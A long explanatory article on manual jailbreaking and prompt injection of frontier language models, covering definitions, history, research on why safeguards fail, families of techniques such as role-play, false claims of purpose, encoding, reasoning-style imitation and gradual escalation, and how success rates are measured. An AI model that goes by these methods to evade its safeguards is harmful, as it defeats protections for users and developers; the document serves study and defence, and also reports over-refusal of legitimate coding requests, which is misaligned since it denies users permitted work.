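# Manual jailbreaking of frontier language models by individual researchers: methods, limits and ethics

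## What are manual jailbreaking and prompt injection?

Jailbreaking a language model means wording a request or a whole conversation so that the model produces something its developer built safeguards to block. The term comes from iPhone owners who "jailbroke" their phones to run software that Apple did not allow. A manual jailbreak is one that a person writes and adjusts by hand, typically in the ordinary chat window. Prompt injection is a related attack on applications that use a language model. An attacker gets text into the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's.

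Neither manual jailbreaking nor prompt injection requires programming skill or access to the model's inner workings. Both work at least some of the time on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available). People often use the terms interchangeably, but the attacks differ in which part of the system the attacker has to get past, so it helps to look first at how a deployed chatbot is built.

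### What stands between a question and an answer

A chatbot is built on a model that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Developers then teach the model to decline harmful requests, a step called refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes practice against jailbreak attempts as part of this training.

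The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* says that the Claude apps start every conversation with one, which supplies current information about Anthropic's products and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. A company that builds a product on another company's model writes its own system prompt. Because a system prompt is only text, the model has to learn to give it more weight than what the user types. OpenAI teaches this as a ranking. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the instruction with the higher level when two conflict. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models behave, tells the model to obey developers and users except in certain categories of request.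 In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), those categories call for a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as it safely can.

Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check what goes into a model and what comes out. At OpenAI, a fast classifier flags any conversation that touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then compares the flagged text with a list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. These can pause a reply midway while another check runs. Anthropic, which released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless, so a request "has to look very clearly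 safe" to get through. When the classifiers trigger, the user gets a notice and a less capable model answers instead.

The last layer applies to accounts. Both companies review past conversations for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI bans offenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a stricter refusal boundary and monitoring that considers more context for accounts the company rates as higher risk. These measures reflect OpenAI's assumption, in its planning for biological and chemical weapons, that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. The company is therefore less concerned about a single reply that gets past one layer.

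The claim that "the model was jailbroken" is therefore ambiguous. OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests in its system card on the bare model, with the production classifiers switched off, and says that they measure one layer. The same ambiguity leads to disputes. SecurityWeek, a trade news outlet, reported that a jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted useful information on explosives, chemistry and other sensitive topics from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. Both could be describing the same screenshots accurately, since they may mean different things by "jailbreak".

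### Four things that go by one name

By a jailbreak, most people mean getting a model to produce forbidden content. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines this formally. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. This gives a new prompt $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, and the model returns a response $R = M(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if $Judge(R, P_{harm})$ is true, meaning that the response fulfils the intent of the original request. $Judge$ takes $P_{harm}$ as input because the transformation may have hidden that intent in $P_j$. The definition covers only the model. Against a commercial product, the same prompt would also have to get past the classifiers, and the attacker would have to avoid attention in later account reviews.

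In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user's text could override an application's instructions to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main text model. A developer could build a translation service by adding the user's text to a standing instruction to translate it. In his text, Goodside told GPT-3 to ignore that instruction and print a joke instead, and GPT-3 did so even when the standing instruction warned about such tricks. The software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's entry into a database command and the database runs part of the entry as code.

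The output in Goodside's case was harmless, so neither refusal training nor a classifier that looks for weapons or hacking would have stopped it. The only defenses against the attack are the system prompt and the training that gives it priority. Databases can reliably prevent injection attacks by receiving commands and data separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how the models are built.

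**Extracting the system prompt.** Willison also showed that a user could make GPT-3 repeat the developer's instructions. He expected this to matter commercially, since a carefully written prompt might be a start-up's main asset. Again, almost the only obstacle is the model's training to respect the developer. Anthropic does not treat prompt extraction as a security problem. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the company lists it as out of scope and says of system prompts that "we even publish them ourselves". But for current models it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Someone who extracts another version learns something new but gains no dangerous capability.

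In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker other than the user plants instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for the user. OpenAI's system card calls an attack "direct" when the user tries to override the developer, and "indirect" when an attacker uses third-party content to try to redirect the model beyond what the user asked for. Monitoring accounts for misuse helps little, because the account belongs to the victim. Developers instead train the model to treat such text as material to read rather than as instructions to follow, and use systems that monitor what the model does next. These defences matter most when the model can take actions as well as produce text.

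*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats jailbreaking as one category of prompt injection. Sander Schulhoff, who runs the HackAPrompt contests, held the same view until a discussion on X changed his mind, as he explained in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024). One participant was Willison, who had been objecting to the mix-up for some time and wrote a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (2024). By his test, which is reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from a developer to untrusted text from someone else.

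Willison's distinction is worth keeping because the two attacks need different remedies. Better refusal training would not have protected the translation service. Taken literally, however, the test is too broad, because nearly all consumer chatbots have a system prompt, so almost any conversation with one joins trusted and untrusted text. A more practical test is which rule the attacker broke. An attack is a jailbreak if it breaks the model developer's rule about harmful content, and a prompt injection if it breaks an instruction about what the application should do. Some attacks break both kinds of rule.

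### By hand or by machine

Researchers also classify attacks by how the text is produced. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates token-level attacks from prompt-level ones. In a token-level attack, a program searches for a sequence of text fragments that suppresses refusal. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the model's internals to calculate which change to a string would make a harmful reply more likely, and repeats this many times. Prompt-level attacks use ordinary, readable language. People who write them by hand rely on role play, fictional settings and the persuasion tricks that con artists use on humans.

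But machines now write readable prompts too. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, describes a method named PAIR in which one model prompts the target and revises its prompt after each reply. OpenAI does something similar in-house with GPT-Red, a model used to attack other models. Programs also generate variants of hand-written prompts, and people ask models to draft or reword their attempts. Pliny the Liberator, probably the best-known manual jailbreaker, credited the Fable 5 result to prompting with several AI agents at once.

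The wording of a prompt is no longer a reliable sign of who wrote it. An attack can still reasonably be called manual when a person chooses the approach, reads the replies and decides what to try next, even if a model helped with the phrasing. It is automated when a program runs that loop unattended. Much current work falls between the two, and published success rates for "human" attacks probably include some of these mixed cases.

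### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour. OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Anthropic's definition is similar but emphasises breadth, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Studies use different thresholds for "universal", so two jailbreaks reported as universal may not be equally powerful.

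Anthropic adds a category of minor jailbreaks, which work only on requests that its classifiers block out of caution. Amazon researchers found a method that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic classified it as minor. Its stated reason was that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but others could check this claim.

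The distinction matters because developers have largely given up on stopping every jailbreak. In a June 2026 statement about access to its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. OpenAI likewise expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and both companies aim to make them slow and expensive to find.

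### From a Twitter joke to a line of work

The security company Preamble found the prompt injection flaw in spring 2022 and reported it privately to OpenAI on May 3, as it later disclosed in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. On May 13, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether something like SQL injection would work on GPT-3 and used the words "prompt-injection attack". Most accounts begin in September 2022, when Goodside posted his examples and Willison named the attack. Willison (2025) has since credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term.

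The public began using the technique within days. On September 15, 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Users got the bot to recite its instructions, and one overrode them to produce unwanted content, a tweet announcing that "we" would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by December users were sharing "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which asked the model to play a character exempt from OpenAI's rules. These became the standard example of a jailbreak, and *JailMeter* uses the name as its label for hand-written prompts that researchers gathered from public platforms. In February 2023 a Stanford student got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to reveal its confidential instructions and its internal codename, Sydney. Another student confirmed the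 result by posing as an OpenAI developer. The same year, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, and attacking models began to change from a pastime into organised work.

Contests came first. In 2023 Schulhoff's company ran HackAPrompt with OpenAI as a partner, and the company says it was twice the size of the White House's later red-teaming event. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points before someone hostile does. The second HackAPrompt was advertised as having more than 100 challenges and over 30,000 participants. Developers also began to pay outsiders for findings through bug bounties and to open standing channels for reports. Anthropic launched one for Fable 5 in mid-2026 through HackerOne, which runs such programmes, and invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks.

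Many kinds of people now do this work. Hobbyists still trade prompts online, some out of curiosity and some because a refusal annoyed them. Independent researchers such as Pliny publish under pseudonyms and can have a large following. Bounty hunters follow a developer's rules in the hope of being paid. Developers also bring in specialist organisations before a release. For Astra, OpenAI worked with the testing firm Gray Swan on indirect prompt injection, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined the model's refusals and did part of its evaluation by hand. Academics write their own prompts and collect other people's. Staff at rival or partner companies also find jailbreaks, as Amazon's staff did. Governments find them too, and the US government tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

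## Why can wording alone get past a model's safeguards?

A jailbreak draws on knowledge the model already has from its training on internet text, which includes malicious code and instructions for illegal activities. Refusal training suppresses that knowledge but does not remove it, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) point out in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*. Whether the model refuses depends on how it processes the text it is given, and in a chat window the user writes much of that text.

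Researchers have published several overlapping explanations of how this computation goes wrong. Most of the direct evidence comes from older models or small open ones, because outsiders cannot examine the internals of the commercial systems.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known account comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who argued in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails for two reasons.

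Wei and colleagues call the first reason **competing objectives**. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can be worded so that refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or writing a very improbable continuation, and the model then sometimes complies with the harmful request. Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. The method behind InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, penalises a model for drifting too far from the original text predictor, even while the model is learning to refuse.

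**Mismatched generalisation** occurs when safety training covers less than a model can understand. The model's initial training includes far more kinds of text, from which it learns to read codes, rare languages and odd formats. It can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues ran 30 methods against GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red teaming. For competing objectives, they compared attacks with near-copies. One attack told the model how to open its reply. It worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4 when the opening was agreeable, and on 6% when it was a neutral greeting. Another set style rules that excluded the usual refusal phrases. It worked on 25% of requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. Since the attacks in each pair were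 so similar, the difference probably came from how the instructions affected the chance of a refusal. However, the numbers are small. The first comparison amounts to seven requests against two, and neither version of that attack worked on Claude.

The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing a stronger model with a weaker one. When researchers put their requests into a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about a third of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never did, because it mostly could not decode the requests.

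Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve either problem. A larger model is still trained to balance the same objectives, and safety training has to cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

They also acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the models were proprietary. Another weakness is that the two categories are broad enough to fit almost any successful prompt after the fact. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood" and the two causes as a prominent hypothesis.

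More recent work supports mismatched generalisation in particular. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for it from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests that never stated the harmful aim, so the model had to infer it from fragments. Two versions of a small, 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with extra safety training still gave unsafe answers 18% and 45% of the time. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.6% before the extra training. Developers can train models to refuse a wider range of requests, but on this evidence a small model does not learn very precisely which ones to refuse.

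### How a reply begins

Wei and colleagues' attack on the opening of a reply exploits a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

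Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then took its base version, which had no safety training, and forced its replies to begin with an apology and a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Gemma-7B. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help.

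Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and teach only the opening. To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues compared the trained model with the base model at each position $k$ of a harmful reply, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{aligned}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{base}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the reply so far, and each $\pi$ is a model's set of probabilities for the next token. The divergence is zero when both models make the same prediction. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful reply is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

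The training data helps to explain this. People do not naturally write example replies that start to help and then refuse. When a model trains on its own replies instead, it nearly always refuses harmful requests from the start, so training almost never penalises what it would do after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal, and it became more robust against several attacks.

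Someone using a chat window can ask the model to begin its reply a particular way but normally cannot write that beginning for it. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2025, Anthropic said developers could write the start of a reply from Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 through the programming interface, but Claude.ai users could not. Manual jailbreaking therefore exploits shallow refusal mostly through prompts that influence how the model is likely to begin its reply.

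It is less clear how well the finding describes current models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls their safety training shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues for this claim. Its own experiment shows that training can move the safety decision out of the opening words and into an explicit assessment of the request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state still registers harm deep into a harmful reply, which suggests that the model can detect that its reply is harmful and still fail to stop.

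Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, but whether they will refuse can often be predicted as that reasoning begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four models that anyone can download, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The token itself predicted very little. The signal rose sharply as the model finished reading the prompt, and after the first fifth of the reasoning the outcome rarely changed, even where the text appeared to weigh both sides. Turning reasoning on did not make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

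In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that the internal signal for refusal dropped abruptly at the first generated token. Forcing the reasoning to begin with one safety-related token cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another. But a defence they built on this finding worked less well against strong jailbreaks. They think this is probably because jailbreak prompts act earlier, by changing the model's internal assessment of whether the request is harmful.

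These results modify the 2024 account. The opening words of a reply can still affect whether the model complies or refuses, but much of that decision seems to form while the model processes the prompt, which the user controls. Whether this holds for the largest commercial models is unknown, since none of these experiments examined the internals of one.

### Who is speaking

A model receives the system prompt, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any web pages it reads as one continuous stream of text. Markers label each part with a role, which is supposed to determine how much authority the text has. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) present evidence of what they call **role confusion**, in which models infer who is speaking largely from style, and the style often overrides the label.

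Their main test exploited reasoning models' reliance on their own chain of thought. They added text in the style of that reasoning to a user's message and sent it to six OpenAI models, including the open gpt-oss pair and GPT-5. The models had resisted nearly all plain requests and standard jailbreaks, but the imitation often succeeded. When the researchers had another model reword the added text to keep the argument but remove the style, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

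Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a classifier to identify the role from the model's internal values. Since only the markers varied, the classifier could not learn to associate a role with a writing style. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation with gpt-oss-20b. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text.

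The same measure predicted which attacks would work. The researchers ranked 626 attempts by how strongly the added text registered as the model's own reasoning. The success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

This is some of the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because Ye and colleagues changed the style while holding the argument fixed, and measured the effect on both the model's internals and its behaviour. But they could examine the internals of only four open models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so for GPT-5 they have only behavioural evidence. Another model wrote the imitation text, so the success rates do not measure how often handwritten attempts succeed. Role confusion also explains only jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted source, and Ye and colleagues accept that not all jailbreaks do this.

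Role confusion may also explain why training against known attacks is not enough. A model can resist an attack because it correctly identifies the text as coming from an untrusted source, or because it has memorised what such attacks look like. Memorisation fails when someone finds a new phrasing. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely mostly on memorisation, and that a model cannot easily treat imitations of its own reasoning as untrusted without doing the same to its actual reasoning.

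### Why classifiers fail differently

Safety classifiers do not have to converse with users or please them, so they do not have the same conflict between helping and refusing. However, as Wei and colleagues noted, a filter cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot decode, even if the model behind it can decode the request easily.

Dual-use requests are a harder problem. A request to find the weak points in a piece of software may come from its maintainer or from someone who plans to attack it, and both may word it identically. A classifier cannot distinguish them from the text alone, because the difference lies in what the person will do with the answer. The developer has to decide how strict to make the classifier, and a stricter setting catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate requests.

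Anthropic's classifiers block ambiguous cybersecurity requests as well as harmful ones. Anthropic calls the blocked requests that are probably harmless a **safety margin**. Minor jailbreaks usually unlock only requests within this margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch and accepted that the extra refusals would frustrate users. Blocking a newly found jailbreak can widen the margin further. After the Amazon researchers reported their method, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

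That method shows that a small change in wording may be enough. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report on it, said that Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. In the passages that Willison (2026) collected, she argues that these were legitimate defensive requests and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. If she is right, some of the requests that get past a classifier are for work that the developer would want the model to do.

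### The main families of approach

Public taxonomies classify hand-written jailbreaks differently. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts manual methods under Wei and colleagues' two causes. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) list seven families, drawn from earlier taxonomies and from 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students attacked a small Italian–English model. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) has five categories, based on interviews with 28 practitioners. It describes itself as a snapshot of late 2022 and early 2023 and notes that many of the techniques had already stopped working on the most popular models. Four broad approaches recur across these taxonomies.

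The DAN prompts use role-play, while some users set the request inside a story instead. NIST places role-play under competing objectives because staying in character is also an instruction to follow. Developers can train models to resist role-play attacks, but this training can be too broad. In Wei and colleagues' tests, every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, but the model also refused a harmless request with the same framing.

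A user can also claim a respectable purpose, or a position that would justify an answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classes claims of educational or research purpose as a case of competing objectives, because they strengthen the model's tendency to help. Such claims also exploit the dual-use problem, since many are true and the model usually cannot check them. Claims of authority over the model may work through role confusion. Ye and colleagues found that even a plain statement about who was speaking could change how a model represented the text.

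A user can disguise a request, for instance by changing its spelling, encoding it or translating it, and the model can still work out what it means. This is the standard case of mismatched generalisation.

Gradual escalation spreads a harmful aim over many turns, each of which looks acceptable. Its success is harder to attribute to a single cause, and Wei and colleagues left it as an open question. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that existing defences are mostly built around single prompts, whereas in gradual escalation the intent may become explicit only late in the conversation. That would make it another case of mismatched generalisation. Shallow refusal may also contribute, if a run of cooperative replies has the same effect as an agreeable opening, but Qi and colleagues did not test conversations.

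Dhahbi and Thimmaraju provide the best comparison of these approaches on more recent commercial models. They sent 3,312 single-message tests to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 13 techniques grouped by the kind of check each was meant to evade. On a scale that gives partial credit for partial leaks, techniques aimed at checks on a prompt's literal wording scored only 13%, while those aimed at checks on the model's output scored 72% to 79%. The models also remained vulnerable to prompts that misrepresented the user's intent. The researchers inferred the checks from outside the systems, so their account of the defences is a hypothesis. All three models are also older than Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

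One practitioner in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* expected approaches that rely on ambiguity about what is appropriate to outlast direct attempts to override instructions. The weakness of literal disguises, such as encodings and misspellings, fits that forecast. Developers can add more of these disguises to the training data, but they cannot do the same for a request whose harmfulness depends on facts outside the conversation.

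## How often do hand-written jailbreaks succeed?

Published success rates for jailbreaks range from under 0.1% to 100%, and much of that range comes from differences in measurement. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attack worked. Studies differ in what counts as an attempt, who judges the result and which safeguards are left on. Headline figures often omit these details, and they mean very little without them.

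### What a success rate measures

The same contest can produce very different success rates, depending on whether one counts submissions or scenarios. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents by prompt injection. Between 0% and 44% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, the task and the defence. But when the researchers examined 29 of the scenarios, they found that at least one participant had succeeded in each, a rate of 100%.

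The success rate per submission also depends on how attackers behave. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence and 23.8% succeeded with a filter in front of it. The prize money is a more plausible explanation for the higher rate than the filter making the model easier to attack. It rewarded the shortest working prompt, so anyone who had found a working prompt had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each counted as another attempt.

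A jailbreak's reported success rate can depend as much on the judge as on the attack. Most studies use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and a single judge can wrongly count a reply that opens agreeably but offers nothing of substance. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models and had five judge models from different companies check every apparent success, counting it only if four of the five agreed. This check confirmed 93.8% of the apparent successes in one set of attacks but only 15.5% in another. The strictest judge rated 20.0% of the replies harmful and the most lenient 66.5%, so a study using only the most lenient judge could have reported a rate three times as high as one using only the strictest.

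Automated judges also miss real jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 replies. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

The success rate also depends on which prompts are tested. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its classifiers on a sample of prompts that human testers had written, and about 14% succeeded. Only about 16% succeeded against a version with no safety training, so the low rate is weak evidence that the model was robust. The testers had probably reworded the questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained what the graders were looking for. On a separate set of machine-generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the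 researchers had first removed every prompt that did not work on a model without safety training.

The same model can score very differently depending on the type of attack. *aiXamine* (2026), a testing framework, rates robustness from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 scored about 95 against a collection of known jailbreaks and 96 against ciphers, but 20 against PAIR, the automated method that revises its prompt after each reply. Its overall score was 70, which is far from all three.

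Comparisons of success rates are therefore safest within a single study that uses the same requests, attacks and judge for every model. Differences between rates from separate papers are rarely meaningful.

### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

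$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%. By this calculation, a model that resists 99% of attempts offers little protection against someone who can spend an afternoon trying.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose that one harmful request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but someone who picks a request at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. Actual models fall between this case and full independence. In Sharma and colleagues' trial, testers submitted four successful reports for the hardest of ten questions and more than 30 for the easiest. Repetition also brings diminishing returns. Nasr and colleagues' automated search could make up to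 800 queries per scenario but mostly stopped making progress after 100 to 200.

However, a person reads each refusal and changes approach, so the twentieth attempt may be much better than the first. On a commercial service, though, a long run of failed attempts may draw attention to the account and end in a ban. The formula is a useful warning about small percentages, but it does not predict what a particular attacker will achieve.

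Studies of well-defended systems therefore often measure effort instead. They ask how many hours or dollars it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

### Scale AI's trial with professional testers

The best-known evidence that people could beat defences built to stop automated attacks is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Most of the team, which included Riley Goodside, worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially. They gave experienced testers 240 harmful requests and an ordinary chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester succeeded only partially, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o then checked the jailbreaks that the reviewers had approved.

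People tried to jailbreak four research defences applied to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. Against one defence, people succeeded on 51.7% of requests and the automated attacks on 8.3%. The rates were 75.4% and 10.0% against another, and 87.9% and 68.3% against the third. People succeeded on 70.4% of requests against the fourth defence, whose developers had reported 0% under automated attack.

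The summary given in many accounts, "over 70% for humans, single digits for machines", fits two of the four defences well. People succeeded on only about half of the requests against a third defence, and automated attacks did quite well against the fourth.

Successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them needed more than one turn. The automated attacks had only a single turn, so part of the gap may reflect the format rather than human skill. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison. They published 537 of the successful conversations, with the model's replies removed, so that others could build defences against them.

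The testers also attacked a model from which researchers had tried to erase dangerous biological knowledge. They found 30 minutes too short, so they worked without a time limit, for 240 hours in total. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined, but lower than their rate against any of the other defences. Most of the testers had no training in biology, and Li and colleagues suspect that extracting highly technical knowledge takes some expertise in the subject.

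None of this gives a rate for current commercial products. The models were small, and no separate classifier checked the conversations.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has given people much more time to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained on machine-generated examples using a written list of what is permitted and forbidden. For the first large trial, it invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a single technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The top reward was $15,000.

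Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The testers submitted 113 reports. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Nine reports met this standard on more than six questions, but none met it on all ten. When the researchers required the full level of detail, no report answered more than five questions.

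The result was strong, but the prototype refused ordinary requests too often to be sold, blocking about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the bounty's testers had not attacked that version.

The grading also made the results harder to interpret. The most successful testers mainly exploited the scoring, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain the right terms. Many of the partial successes were therefore probably less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but Anthropic traced it to a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the classifier, which is fair, although the answers would have been just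 as useful to a real attacker.

Willison objected to the goal itself, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. Anthropic reasons that a non-expert building a weapon would need reliable help at many steps. In a simple model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of ten detailed answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Here the earlier formula favours the defender, but it has the same weakness, because an attacker can retry a failed step or look for the missing answer elsewhere. Willison's objection is strongest for harms that require only one good answer.

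In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight levels within six days, by which time participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent roughly 3,700 hours. According to an unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, four of the 339 active participants had passed every level by the end, and one had a universal jailbreak. The earlier bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak, is often cited without this later result. The 3,700 hours include time spent by everyone who failed, so they don't show how long a universal jailbreak takes.

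Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report trials of four successive designs. The older design checked the model's input and output separately, while the newer ones checked each reply together with the request. Testers again had eight CBRN questions. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and universal if it got answers to all eight.

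| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Single classifier reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

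The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a large practical improvement on the first prototype, which refused 44%. There is only weak evidence that it is also harder to break than the two-stage version. At the two-stage version's rate, testers would have found between one and two high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. The bounty's questions and payments also changed between trials.

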